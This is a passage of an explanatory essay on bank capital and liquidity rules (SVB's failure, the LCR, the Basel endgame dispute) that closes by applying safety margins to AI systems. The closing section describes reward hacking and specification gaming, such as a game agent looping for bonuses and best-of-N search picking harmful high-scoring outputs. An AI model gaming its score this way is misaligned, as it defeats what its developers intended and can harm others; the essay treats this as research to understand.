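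In 2019 the Federal Reserve issued a "tailoring rule" that sorts large banks into four categories. Category I contains the global systemically important banks, and Category IV, with the mildest requirements, contains most banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. *The Biden Administration's Fact Sheet on the Regulation of Large Regional Banks*, a post on the blog bankregblog, explains how the rule changed the liquidity coverage ratio (LCR). Before 2019, the full LCR applied to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion of foreign exposure, and other banks with at least $50 billion in assets had to meet an easier version set at about 70% of the full ratio. Since 2019, the LCR has applied to a Category IV bank only if it has at least $50 billion of short-term wholesale funding, which is mainly borrowing from financial markets.

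SVB never reached $250 billion in assets, but its foreign exposure passed $10 billion in 2020. In its April 2023 review of the failure, the Federal Reserve compared the rules SVB faced with those it would have faced without the changes.

| | Old rules | Rules in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| LCR | Full ratio | None |
| Unrealized losses on some bonds | Reduce capital | Bank may leave them out |
| Federal Reserve stress test | Yearly from 2020 | First one due in 2024 |
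| Bank's own capital stress test | Twice a year | None |
| Bank's own liquidity stress test | Monthly | Quarterly |

The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because SVB could have avoided the first two requirements by keeping its foreign exposure below $10 billion. It would then have had to meet only the easier version of the LCR.

Supporters of the 2018 law argued that banks below $250 billion posed less risk to the financial system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023). SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, made a similar case to Congress in 2015, as his bank approached the $50 billion threshold. According to Mother Jones (2023), he said stricter oversight would cost SVB millions that it could otherwise lend, and that the bank had a "low risk profile". SVB spent about $500,000 lobbying to change Dodd-Frank,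 according to California Local's *In SVB Collapse, Silicon Valley Demands Government Protect it From Itself*.

SVB was a small part of a large lobbying campaign. PBS's *Hundreds of lobbyists pushed government to water down banking regulations* describes local bankers flying to Washington from across the country, and 32 meetings between Democratic senator Jon Tester and bank officials from his state. The bill combined relief for these small banks with the higher threshold that midsize banks wanted. It passed with the votes of 33 Democrats in the House and 16 in the Senate, as Guynn (2024) noted in testimony to Congress.

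### How the bank failed

SVB's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021, as investors poured money into technology companies, which deposited it at SVB. Nearly 90% of its deposits were uninsured, according to MUFG's *A closer look at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). SVB put most of the new money into long-term bonds, which paid little because interest rates were very low.

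When interest rates rise, old bonds lose value because new ones pay more. Russo (2023), in *Tailoring Liquidity Rules Did Not Cause the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, calculates that a ten-year US Treasury bond paying 1% loses almost a quarter of its value if the market rate rises to 4%. The Federal Reserve raised rates sharply from 2022. SVB removed contracts that would have protected it against higher rates, in order to maintain its short-term profits. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review adds that SVB had exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 the bank responded by changing its assumptions about how long depositors would stay, which lowered the measured risk without reducing the actual risk.

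By March 2023, SVB had about $15 billion of unrealized losses, meaning losses on bonds it had not sold, against about $16 billion of capital. Technology companies were raising less money and withdrawing deposits to pay their bills. On 8 March, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors.

The announcement alarmed SVB's depositors, many of whom shared the same investors and followed the same news on social media. They withdrew about $42 billion on 9 March, and the bank's managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, for a total of roughly 85% of its deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008. SVB had not tested during 2022 whether it could borrow from the Federal Reserve, and it did not have the necessary collateral in place.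 California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

The failure weakened the argument that banks of this size pose little risk to the system. To stop the panic, the government guaranteed even the uninsured deposits at SVB and at Signature Bank in New York. First Republic Bank failed soon afterward. Metrick observes in *The Failure of Silicon Valley Bank and the Panic of 2023* that three of the four largest bank failures in American history took place within two months. The danger came more from depositors' fear that other banks had the same weaknesses than from what SVB owed those banks. A threshold based on each bank's size misses a weakness that many midsize banks share.

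### Would SVB have passed the liquidity test?

The Federal Reserve estimates that SVB would have fallen short of the full LCR in every month from March 2022 to February 2023. In February 2023 it would have needed another $14 billion of liquid assets. Outside analysts reached different results. Russo, the chief economist for the Republicans on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, cites two estimates by Bill Nelson of the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, and one by Greg Feldberg of Yale.

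| Estimate | Assumed outflow over 30 days | LCR |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, December 2022 | About $87 billion | 91% |
| Federal Reserve, February 2023 | About $80 billion | 83% |
| Nelson, lower outflow | $52 billion | 101% |
| Nelson, higher outflow | $70 billion | 75% |
| Greg Feldberg | $71 billion | 75% |

*The Federal Reserve's outflows are worked out from its ratios and the shortfalls it reported.*

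The Federal Reserve's estimates deserve the most weight because the Fed had SVB's own liquidity reports, which outside analysts lacked. But the estimates depend heavily on how one classifies uninsured company deposits, which have a run-off rate of 25% if the companies need them for payments and 40% if not. On $150 billion of deposits, the difference is $22.5 billion, which is more than SVB's shortfall.

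SVB could also have passed the test without becoming much safer. Mortgage securities can make up at most 40% of the liquid assets that count toward the LCR, and SVB held too many of them. Greg Feldberg pointed out that the bank could easily have exchanged some for long-term Treasuries, according to Clifford Chance's *What we are learning from the collapse of SVB and Signature* (2023). That would have raised the ratio but left SVB exposed to rising interest rates.

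Even a bank that met the full LCR could not have survived this run on its liquid assets alone. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, about half of what the LCR assumed would leave in a month, on the Federal Reserve's figures. With the $100 billion expected to leave the next day, the total was 1.6 to 1.8 times the monthly assumption. The $14 billion that SVB lacked to meet the full LCR would have covered a tenth of that total. The economist Darrell Duffie says that more deposits left SVB in one day than the LCR assumed would leave in a month, but on the Federal Reserve's figures this is true only if the expected withdrawals are included. Russo, using Greg Feldberg's lower outflow figure, calculates that SVB would have needed an LCR of 200%.

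Russo also estimates that meeting the full LCR would have reduced SVB's risk of running out of liquid assets by less than one percentage point. This estimate is much less persuasive because it relies on the past growth of SVB's deposits and a normal distribution. Under that model, a run like the actual one had a probability of practically zero.

The strongest case for the LCR is that it might have changed SVB's behavior before the run. The old rules would have required SVB to publish its ratio every quarter, giving its managers a reason to buy more liquid assets or raise capital in 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* concludes that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

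### Losses that the ratios left out

A liquidity ratio doesn't show whether a bank is solvent. The American LCR counts bonds at market value (FedFin, 2023), so it falls when bonds lose value, but a bank can still pass it after losing much of its capital. Suppose the example bank in the section on ratios holds its 20 of Treasuries entirely in ten-year bonds paying 1%, and the market rate rises to 4%.

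| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Market value of Treasuries | 20 | 15.1 |
| LCR | 182% | 137% |
| CET1 ratio, ignoring the loss | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| CET1 ratio, counting the loss | 13.3% | 5.2% |

*Tax left out.*

The bank has lost more than half of its equity but still passes the LCR comfortably. Its reported capital ratio doesn't change if the rules ignore the loss, and it never needed any risk-weighted capital against its Treasuries because they have a risk weight of zero.

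Whether such a loss counts depends partly on how the bank labels its bonds. Bonds it may sell are "available for sale", and those it intends to keep until the borrower repays them are "held to maturity". The balance sheet shows available-for-sale bonds at market value, but American rules let most banks leave the resulting gains and losses out of their regulatory capital. Held-to-maturity bonds appear at roughly what the bank paid, so a fall in their price affects neither the balance sheet nor regulatory capital.

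The old rules would have made SVB count its losses on available-for-sale bonds. This would have lowered its CET1 ratio from 12.1% to 10.4% at the end of 2022, still well above the 7% it needed. Most of its losses were on held-to-maturity bonds, which banks didn't have to count under the old rules either. If the whole $15 billion had counted, with a similar adjustment for tax, the ratio would have been about 2%.

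There is a reasonable case for ignoring losses on bonds that a bank will keep. The government repays a Treasury in full when it matures, and counting every change in price would make capital ratios swing with interest rates. But a bank can wait for repayment only if its depositors leave their money in, and SVB's uninsured depositors had strong reason to withdraw theirs once they doubted the bank.

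An earlier stress test might not have revealed the problem either. In its severe scenario for 2022, the Federal Reserve assumed that interest rates on Treasuries would fall, which would have raised the value of SVB's bonds. The old rules required banks to run their own tests, which might have worked better because each bank had to consider risks specific to its business.

### Rules or supervision

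Supervisors already knew about many of SVB's problems. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. From July 2022 it repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress test, which put it in breach of a regulation that did apply to it. Supervisors treated the shortfall as an operational matter and did not order the bank to correct it immediately. They spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would require SVB to improve its risk management, and the bank failed before they delivered it. They might have reacted just as slowly to a low liquidity coverage ratio (LCR).

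The Federal Reserve's 2023 review, which examined its own conduct in a matter of weeks, blamed SVB's managers, slow supervisors and the easing of the rules. Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, wanted an outside review, and the Fed hired the consulting firm Starling Trust Sciences. Starling's first findings, published in September 2026, attribute the supervisors' failure to a culture of risk aversion and to decisions spread among too many people, not to deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. Its second report, published on 30 November, found that supervisors had known of serious weaknesses months in advance but never got the bank to fix its interest-rate risk, and that similar problems had recurred under different officials and policies, the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (2026) reported. Starling plans two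 more reports, the last in early 2027.

Starling's independence is in dispute. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators objected that the firm appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, who designed the 2019 easing as vice chair for supervision. Bowman had voted for the easing. Several former Federal Reserve employees refused to take part, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. Campbell (2026) points out in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that the first report mainly reassessed three earlier government reviews. The report therefore adds little new evidence about the effect of the rules.

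Both reviews agree that supervisors acted too slowly, and the size threshold was one reason. In July 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the size at which a bank moves to its large-bank supervisors from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank was growing quickly. When SVB crossed the new threshold, its supervisory team grew from about eight people to 20, and the new team needed time to make its own assessment. Staff also told the 2023 reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. The 2018 and 2019 changes affected how closely supervisors watched the bank, so faulting supervision doesn't rule out those changes as a cause.

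### Redrawing the line

In March 2026 regulators proposed that Category III and IV banks include most unrealized gains and losses on available-for-sale bonds in their capital. The Congressional Research Service reports that this would raise their required capital by 2.6%, though other proposed changes would more than offset the increase. The proposal would fix only a small part of what went wrong at SVB, because losses on held-to-maturity bonds would still not count. Banks could also avoid some of the effect by classifying more bonds as held to maturity.

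The Federal Reserve is also designing a way to adjust its fixed dollar thresholds automatically every five years, according to the Chinese newspaper 证券时报 (Securities Times, 2026). Without adjustment, inflation gradually brings banks under stricter rules even if they haven't grown in real terms. *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that banks hope regulators will tie the thresholds to economic growth. This would usually raise the thresholds faster than tying them to inflation alone.

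Indexing the threshold would raise it much less than Congress did in 2018. A threshold of $50 billion in 2010, growing by 5% a year, would have reached about $74 billion by 2018, while Congress raised it to $250 billion. SVB would have crossed the indexed threshold in 2020. Regular adjustments might also give banks less reason to lobby for a single large increase.

Regulators could instead lower the threshold for the full LCR, as former Federal Reserve governors Daniel Tarullo and Jeremy Stein proposed with several co-authors, according to American Banker's *Former Fed officials*. More banks would then bear the cost, including many with stable deposits. A threshold based on uninsured deposits would target the banks most exposed to a run. The 2019 rule included a $50 billion limit on short-term wholesale funding, a risky source of funds, but SVB reached it only in December 2022 and would have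 had until the last quarter of 2023 to comply with the easier LCR. A bank could still try to avoid a threshold based on uninsured deposits, for example by splitting large deposits among several banks so that insurance covers more of each.

Whichever measure regulators choose, a fast-growing bank can become much larger before stricter requirements take effect. SVB's assets tripled in two years, but its first Federal Reserve stress test was not due until more than two years after it entered Category IV. Regulators can shorten this delay by making banks prepare before they reach a threshold. The Federal Reserve has done this when approving some mergers, for example by requiring U.S. Bancorp to submit quarterly plans for meeting the requirements of the next category up.

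## Keeping the rule in force: the US dispute of 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, four months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, American regulators proposed to raise large banks' capital requirements by about 16%. In March 2026 they proposed a package that would lower the largest banks' requirements by about 5%. Both proposals would put the last part of the international Basel III agreement, which Americans call the Basel endgame, into American law.

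### From an increase to a cut

The Federal Reserve writes capital rules with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Their 2023 proposal covered banks with at least $100 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposed rules to strengthen capital requirements* (2023) estimated that CET1 requirements would rise by 16% across the affected holding companies, mainly at the largest and most complex ones. Most banks already had enough capital to comply, and the requirements would not have taken full effect until July 2028. Cecchetti, Schoenholtz and Kress put the increase at nearly 20% for the largest banks.

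Two of the six members of the Federal Reserve Board, including Michelle Bowman, voted against the proposal. By the middle of 2024, Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve's chair, and Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, had promised Congress that the agencies would largely start over. In a speech that September, Barr outlined a version that would raise the largest banks' requirements by 9%, but the agencies never formally proposed it. The new Trump administration froze pending regulations in January 2025, and Bowman took over Barr's post later that year.

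In March 2026 the agencies withdrew the 2023 proposal and issued three new ones, covering the largest banks, all other banks and the G-SIB surcharge. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) said that together they would reduce capital requirements modestly for large banks and moderately for smaller banks. Barr, who was still a governor, cast the Federal Reserve's only vote against the package. He warned that the changes could "harm the resilience of banks and the U.S. financial system", as quoted by the R Street Institute, a think tank that supports them.

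| Version | Estimated change | What the estimate measures |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 proposal | +16% | CET1 requirement, all affected holding companies |
| July 2023 proposal | Nearly +20% | Capital requirement, largest banks |
| September 2024 plan | +9% | Capital requirement, largest banks |
| March 2026 endgame proposal alone | +1.4% | CET1 requirement, nine largest holding companies |
| The same, with changes to the surcharge and stress tests | −4.8% | CET1 requirement, nine largest holding companies |
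| All changes since late 2025 | −5.6% | Tier 1 requirement, Category III and IV holding companies |
| All changes since late 2025 | Up to −7.9% | Tier 1 requirement, smaller holding companies |

Bowman told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected the Federal Reserve to adopt the final rules by the end of the year, according to Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026), a Reuters report. The vote scheduled for 10 December will cover all three proposals, according to Gayed. The estimates in the table are based on the March versions, and the final rules may differ from those.

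### Why the published percentages differ

People arguing about the 2023 proposal quoted increases of 11% to 25%. Most of these figures were compatible, in some cases because they described different banks. An opinion article in Fortune (2024) gave 16% to 25% for banks with more than $750 billion in assets and about 11% for smaller ones.

Other figures were for risk-weighted assets, not capital. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Basel III ‘Endgame’* (2023), a law firm's summary, reports the agencies' estimate that risk-weighted assets would rise by 20%. If a bank must keep the same ratio, its required capital rises by 20% too. But American banks have to meet several requirements at once, and a bank's required capital rises only to the extent that the new calculation exceeds the strictest of the old ones. Overall, required capital can therefore rise by less than risk-weighted assets.

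Estimates also depend on which part of a banking group they cover. According to Debevoise, the 2026 endgame proposal alone would raise CET1 requirements by 1.4% at the largest holding companies but lower them by 4.8% at the banks they own, because trading and operational risks are concentrated elsewhere in the group. By coincidence, the full package would also lower the holding companies' requirements by 4.8%. The 7.1% cut that Gayed reports for banks with less than $100 billion in assets likewise covers only one proposal and applies to the banks, not their holding companies.

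The Congressional Research Service writes that the 2023 proposal would have raised required capital by 9%, but the agencies estimated 16%. The 9% figure looks like a mistake. It comes from Barr's 2024 plan, which the Service may have confused with the 2023 proposal.

Converting a percentage into dollars can also mislead. In a comment letter that the Bank Policy Institute commissioned, the finance professor Anthony Saunders (2024) calculated that a 16% increase in required capital came to $180 billion. He applied the 16% to the $1.13 trillion of CET1 that 34 large holding companies were required to have. Most of them already had more than the minimum, so the companies would have had to raise much less than $180 billion.

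Averages also hide large differences between banks. The agencies estimated that the effect of the 2026 endgame proposal on the nine largest holding companies would have a standard deviation of 8.7%. A company one standard deviation above the average would face an increase of about 10%, while one the same distance below would get a cut of about 7%.

### The campaign against the 2023 proposal

The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, ran a campaign called "Stop Basel Endgame". According to Knowledge at Wharton, the campaign warned that banks would be less able to offer mortgages, car loans, credit cards and small-business loans. It advertised at halftime on Sunday Night Football, which about 20 million people watch. *Sunday night football and the Basel III endgame* describes one advertisement that showed the unsmiling faces of Americans trying to get ahead. The article also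 notes the unusual alliance behind the campaign, which included David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs; the Blue Dogs, a group of moderate Democrats in Congress; and the NAACP, the civil rights organization.

The banks' allies had their own reasons to object. Housing groups feared that loans to people with small down payments would become more expensive. Farm and business groups expected banks to charge more for the derivatives their members use to fix the price of crops or fuel in advance. Pension funds disliked a provision that limited the lower risk weight for investment-grade companies to those with publicly traded securities. These groups' objections made it easier for members of Congress to oppose the rule without seeming to side with Wall Street.

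The FDIC's file on the proposal, *Regulatory Capital Rule*, contains 368 comments and records of 66 meetings. Some of the comments were hostile, but about 30 academics signed a joint letter in support. Admati was one of them, though she thought the proposal too weak. She says that, in her experience, bank executives have many more ways than academics to reach policymakers.

The trade groups also prepared for a lawsuit. In September 2023 they told the agencies that relying on unpublished data violated the law on how regulators make rules. Saunders's letter supported a related complaint, that the agencies had not weighed the rule's costs against its benefits. The agencies had predicted a "slight reduction in bank lending" and said that a more resilient financial system would be worth it, but had estimated neither effect. In October 2023 the agencies began to collect more data from banks and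 extended the comment period to January 2024. The groups never had a final rule to challenge, but in December 2024 they sued the Federal Reserve over its stress tests, whose models it had never opened to public comment.

Cecchetti, Schoenholtz and Kress say that the industry's opposition effectively killed the original proposal. The timing partly supports them. Before the presidential election of November 2024, the agencies had promised to start again, and Barr had cut the planned increase for the largest banks roughly in half. The industry's campaign and the dissent within the agencies can explain those two steps. The further change, from a 9% increase to a cut, came after the election had brought in new regulators.

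### Were the objections right?

The banks' most technical objection was that the proposal counted some risks twice. The stress capital buffer already covers losses from fraud, lawsuits and system failures in a hypothetical recession. The proposal would also have added these operational risks to the risk-weighted assets that determine most banks' requirements. The American Bankers Association's ABA Banking Journal (2024) estimated that this would require $156 billion more capital, even though the stress tests already included $138 billion of operational losses. *The Cost of Implementing the Basel III Endgame Framework* (2024), another comment letter, made the same complaint about trading losses.

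For example, with a stress capital buffer of 3.8%, the bank from the section on ratios needs equity equal to 11.8% of its 60 in risk-weighted assets, or 7.1. Suppose operational losses account for half a percentage point of the buffer, and a new rule adds 6 to risk-weighted assets for operational risk.

| | Risk-weighted assets | Required ratio | Equity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | 60 | 11.8% | 7.1 |
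| New operational-risk charge | 66 | 11.8% | 7.8 |
| New charge, with operational losses removed from the stress test | 66 | 11.3% | 7.5 |

*Assumes that the larger risk-weighted assets do not change the rest of the buffer.*

Some overlap is reasonable, because a bank that has used up its buffer in a recession could still suffer another fraud, and the minimum has to cover that. But the banks were right that regulators should look at the two amounts together. In 2026 the agencies did this, reducing the losses in the stress test while adding the new charge. The combined requirement for operational risk at the largest holding companies would still rise from $113 billion to $130 billion.

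The size of the charge was a separate dispute. The formula uses a bank's volume of business to estimate its operational risk. Saunders objected that the agencies had not justified the formula's inputs. Business volume is a crude measure, since a bank that earns steady fees from managing investments may have few operational losses. The 2026 proposal keeps the formula but, according to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), reduces the charge for investment management and some other services with lower observed risk.

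The banks and housing groups had a good case on mortgages, though the stakes for a borrower were modest. The 2023 proposal added 20 percentage points to the Basel risk weights for most home loans. The weight on a loan for more than 90% of a home's value would have risen from the usual American 50% to 70%. With a capital requirement of 10.5%, the bank would have needed $7.35 of equity for every $100 lent instead of $5.25. If shareholders demand a return of 13% and lenders 3%, the extra equity would cost $0.21 a year per $100 lent, or $630 on a loan of $300,000. The true cost would be lower if shareholders accepted a smaller return from a safer bank. Borrowers with a down payment of 20% would have seen no increase, because the weight on their loans would have stayed at 50%.

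Regulators had added the 20 points partly to prevent large banks from gaining an advantage over small ones, which had to use the 50% weight. In 2026 they instead solved this problem by adopting the Basel weights for large banks and reducing the weights on some mortgages for small ones. This treats the two groups more equally but leaves less capital behind the loans.

Banks also complained that the terms were stricter than those abroad. Writing for SIFMA, a securities industry group, Zhang, Ryan and McDowell (2023) argued in *The Federal Reserve Should Remove “Gold-Plating” in the Basel III Endgame* that American rules already exceeded the Basel standards and that the proposal would widen the gap. Saunders pointed out that the Bank of England expected its version of the same reforms to raise banks' CET1 by only about 3.1%. The comparison suggests that much of the American increase came from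 choices made in Washington.

The British estimate gives less support to Saunders's other claim, that the American proposal might have little or no benefit. The Bank of England put the yearly benefits of its reforms at £21 billion and the costs at £10.8 billion. Saunders considers the Bank's model too simple, but he cites the estimate as proof that regulators can produce one. The 2023 proposal's clearest defect was that it had no such estimate. The 2026 version comes with hundreds of pages of economic analysis.

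Admati rejects the competitiveness argument. She argues that a country gains nothing from banks that succeed abroad because taxpayers subsidize their risks, and she cites the damage that "successful" banks did in Ireland and Iceland. She answers the warning that credit and growth would suffer by arguing that they suffer most when banks have too little equity. These are strong replies to the general claim that American banks have enough capital, but they don't settle whether a particular mortgage should have a risk weight of 50% or 70%.

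Cecchetti, Schoenholtz and Kress avoid much of the dispute by treating whether to adopt the Basel method and how much capital to require as separate decisions. They support higher capital partly because the largest American banks' average leverage ratio fell from a peak of 9% in 2016 to about 7% in 2023, while their risk-weighted ratios did not. They suspect that banks were learning to take more risk without raising their risk-weighted assets.

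They concede that research on the best capital ratio is too inconclusive to decide the matter. The same uncertainty weakens Saunders's argument that American banks are already within the range of published estimates. Those estimates run from about 9% to 60%, so almost any large bank would fall within the range or close to it.

In 2023, regulators combined the decision to adopt the common standard with the decision to raise capital, which gave opponents of higher capital a reason to fight the standard too. Separating the decisions would have protected the standard but not the level of capital. In 2026, the endgame proposal by itself was close to neutral in its effect on capital, and regulators made the cuts through other rules.

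### The cuts outside the endgame

The agencies' estimates for the nine largest holding companies, which Debevoise reproduces, show where the reduction comes from.

| Change, in the order the agencies applied it | Effect on CET1 requirement (points) | Effect on Tier 1 requirement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower leverage ratio | 0 | −2.3 |
| Endgame proposal | +1.4 | +1.6 |
| Lower G-SIB surcharge | −3.8 | −3.2 |
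| New stress test models | −2.4 | −2.1 |
| Total | −4.8 | −6.0 |

*Each figure is the difference between successive cumulative totals.*

Regulators finished the leverage change first, in late 2025. The enhanced supplementary leverage ratio, the American version of the Basel measure, had required the largest holding companies to have Tier 1 capital of 5% of total exposures. They now need 3% plus half of their surcharge under the international method, which comes to 4% for a company with a 2% surcharge. The requirement for their subsidiary banks fell from 6% to no more than 4%.

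Regulators wanted the leverage ratio to stop discouraging banks from holding safe assets such as Treasuries, but a lower requirement is also a weaker backstop against mistaken risk weights. After the change, the nine holding companies' combined leverage requirement fell from 99% of their risk-weighted requirement to 77%, so a bank can understate its risks by more before the leverage ratio constrains it. The fall in leverage ratios that Cecchetti and his coauthors describe is a reason to worry that banks will do so.

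The surcharge proposal would lower the average surcharge from 2.7% to 2.3%, according to the Congressional Research Service. It would also adjust the formula automatically for inflation and economic growth, so that banks would no longer face a higher surcharge merely for growing with the economy.

The Federal Reserve approved its stress test reforms by 6 votes to 1 on 30 September 2026. It will average results over two years and ask for public comment on its models and scenarios every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The comment process answers the complaint about secrecy and also gives banks a yearly opportunity to argue for milder assumptions.

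Smaller banks would get larger reductions. The proposal for them would lower the risk weight of company loans from 100% to 95% and of assets without a specific weight from 100% to 90%. Banks with less than $10 billion in assets can choose a simpler rule, the community bank leverage ratio, which the agencies proposed to lower from 9% to 8%. A bank with $5 billion in assets would then need $400 million of capital instead of $450 million, a reduction of 11%. If it fell below the requirement, it would have four quarters to recover instead of two.

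The Congressional Research Service adds up the changes and finds that required Tier 1 capital would fall by 5.6% to 7.9%, depending on the type of holding company. The net reduction would be 5.6% for Category III and IV banks, which would have to start counting losses on some bonds. These figures leave out the community bank ratio because regulators gave no estimate for it.

These cuts are small compared with the increases after the financial crisis. The fall in the nine largest companies' CET1 requirement, from $860 billion to $818 billion, equals about 0.5% of their risk-weighted assets. In the earlier illustration based on the Basel Committee's figures, the eleventh percentage point of capital is well worth keeping if a crisis costs 60% of a year's output, but only about breaks even if a crisis costs 20%. It is therefore hard to condemn the cuts for their size alone, and the more serious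 concern is that more may follow.

Lower requirements don't necessarily produce more loans either. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) describes the changes as an effort to boost lending, while Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* (2026) also mentions share buybacks and dividends. Gayed recommends JPMorgan's shares partly because the bank could turn the relief directly into higher payouts. Shareholders can invest that money elsewhere, but it no longer absorbs the bank's losses.

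### Tightening after crises and loosening in good times

Historians and legal scholars have found similar reversals from long before the endgame. Jihad Dagher's *Regulatory Cycles* (2018) examined ten famous financial booms and crashes since the eighteenth century. Governments tended to loosen rules or supervision during the boom and tighten them after the crash, and the new rules did not always survive the next boom. Regulators should want the opposite pattern, because rapid credit growth is the best single warning of a banking crisis.

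Dagher chose episodes that ended badly, so the study can't show how often loosening rules is harmless. It also doesn't prove that looser rules caused the crashes, since optimism can encourage both lending and deregulation. But the pattern is convincing evidence that political support for strict rules fades.

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, the legal scholar John Coffee (2012) attributes this pattern to the public losing interest sooner than the industry does. Public anger after a crash can overcome the industry's resistance, but once it fades, the regulated firms still have a large, concentrated interest in weakening the rule. The rule's benefits are spread thinly over millions of people, few of whom follow proposals about risk weights. The endgame dispute fits this account, although the banks' allies show that an industry can also recruit outsiders who expect to bear some of the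 cost.

Roberta Romano, another legal scholar, sees the later loosening more favorably. In *Regulating in the Dark* (2012), she argues that legislators write financial laws in a crisis, when they know least about what went wrong, and should require later reviews to correct mistakes. The mortgage weights of 2023 are the kind of mistake a review can catch. But a review in good times also gives the industry a chance to get rules removed that seem unnecessary only because no crisis has tested them recently.

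The international minimums lasted best in the American case. None of the changes the Congressional Research Service lists lowers the 4.5% minimum for CET1 or the 3% minimum for the leverage ratio. Regulators mostly cut what the United States had added to the Basel standards, such as the fixed two-point addition to the leverage ratio. A government that goes below an agreed minimum has to explain itself to other governments, but one that removes its own additions can say it is returning to the standard. The omission of the output floor shows that international agreement doesn't fully protect a rule.

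Limits written into statute also held. The Collins Amendment, part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, prevents regulators from setting large banks' capital requirements below those that apply to banks generally. ABA Banking Journal (2025) called for its repeal, which suggests that it still constrains regulators. The 2018 banking law lets regulators set the community bank ratio between 8% and 10%. They have proposed 8%, and would need Congress to change the law to go lower. But statutory limits last only while Congress supports them, and the same 2018 law removed many midsize banks from stricter supervision.

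The parts that depended on regulators' judgment were easier to change. New leadership could revise the stress test models and the surcharge formula without a new law or an international agreement. The countercyclical buffer has a related weakness, because regulators have to decide to raise it, and the Federal Reserve never has. An automatic trigger would remove that decision, but it could raise requirements when credit is growing for good reasons.

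Timing helped opponents of an increase more than opponents of a cut. The Basel Committee completed the endgame standards for lending in December 2017, but American regulators did not propose them until July 2023 and had not finalized them when the government changed. The regulators in office in 2026 scheduled their final vote for less than nine months after they proposed the cuts.

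## Choosing a safety margin for an AI system

An AI system has no equity, so a regulator who wants something like a capital buffer must first decide what the system should stay well away from. A developer could limit how hard the system searches for the best result, or keep its actions well inside limits proved safe. It could also hold back a model before its measured abilities reach a dangerous level. These margins differ in how much the developer gives up and how easily an inspector could check them.

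### Why searching harder can do harm

Developers can rarely write down everything they want from an AI system, so they give it a score to increase, which usually leaves something out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling in one place to hit the same bonus repeatedly, and never finished the race.

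Best-of-N selection is a simple way to search harder. The system generates N possible answers, a second program scores them, and the system uses the highest-scoring one. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful but outscores every harmless one, and the values of the harmless answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Answers generated (N) | Average value of the best harmless answer | Chance of choosing a harmful one |
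|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 63% |

The last tenfold increase in search adds less than 0.01 to the value of a harmless answer but makes a harmful answer more than six times as likely.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare picking a model's highest-scoring output to an auction, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under common conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as the search intensifies or reverses once. If quality rises and then falls, they call the turning point the hacking threshold.

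Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured such a reversal in a small language model. On school mathematics problems, the model's accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when the scoring program chose among 512 answers. On harder reasoning problems, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Yu and colleagues then lowered the score of any answer that looked unlike the model's typical ones. After this correction, accuracy on the mathematics problems was 81.1% with 512 answers.

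The damage is sometimes smaller. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested a simulated robot arm on 60 tasks. A verifier, a program that predicts what each possible movement would do, chose each movement from N options. Even when the researchers deliberately put errors into its predictions, raising N from 1 to 75 increased the share of tasks that the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. With an accurate verifier, the share rose to 49.8%.

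On some tasks, searching over more candidates made safe completion much less likely. When the robot had to hand over a soda, safe completion fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues picked out this task because it showed the effect strongly, and each figure comes from only ten attempts. The average over all 60 tasks is therefore a better guide to how often the problem occurs.

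They also tried a milder search, which chooses at random but favors movements with high scores. Under two of the three kinds of error, the best setting they tried raised the rate of safe completion by more than four percentage points compared with always taking the top score. A developer in this position would gain from optimizing less hard, so it would not need a rule requiring it, just as a bank would have some capital without a regulator.

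A required margin matters when a harder search still benefits the developer but harms someone else. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. The system's owner might profit from the crash.

### Taylor's quantilizer

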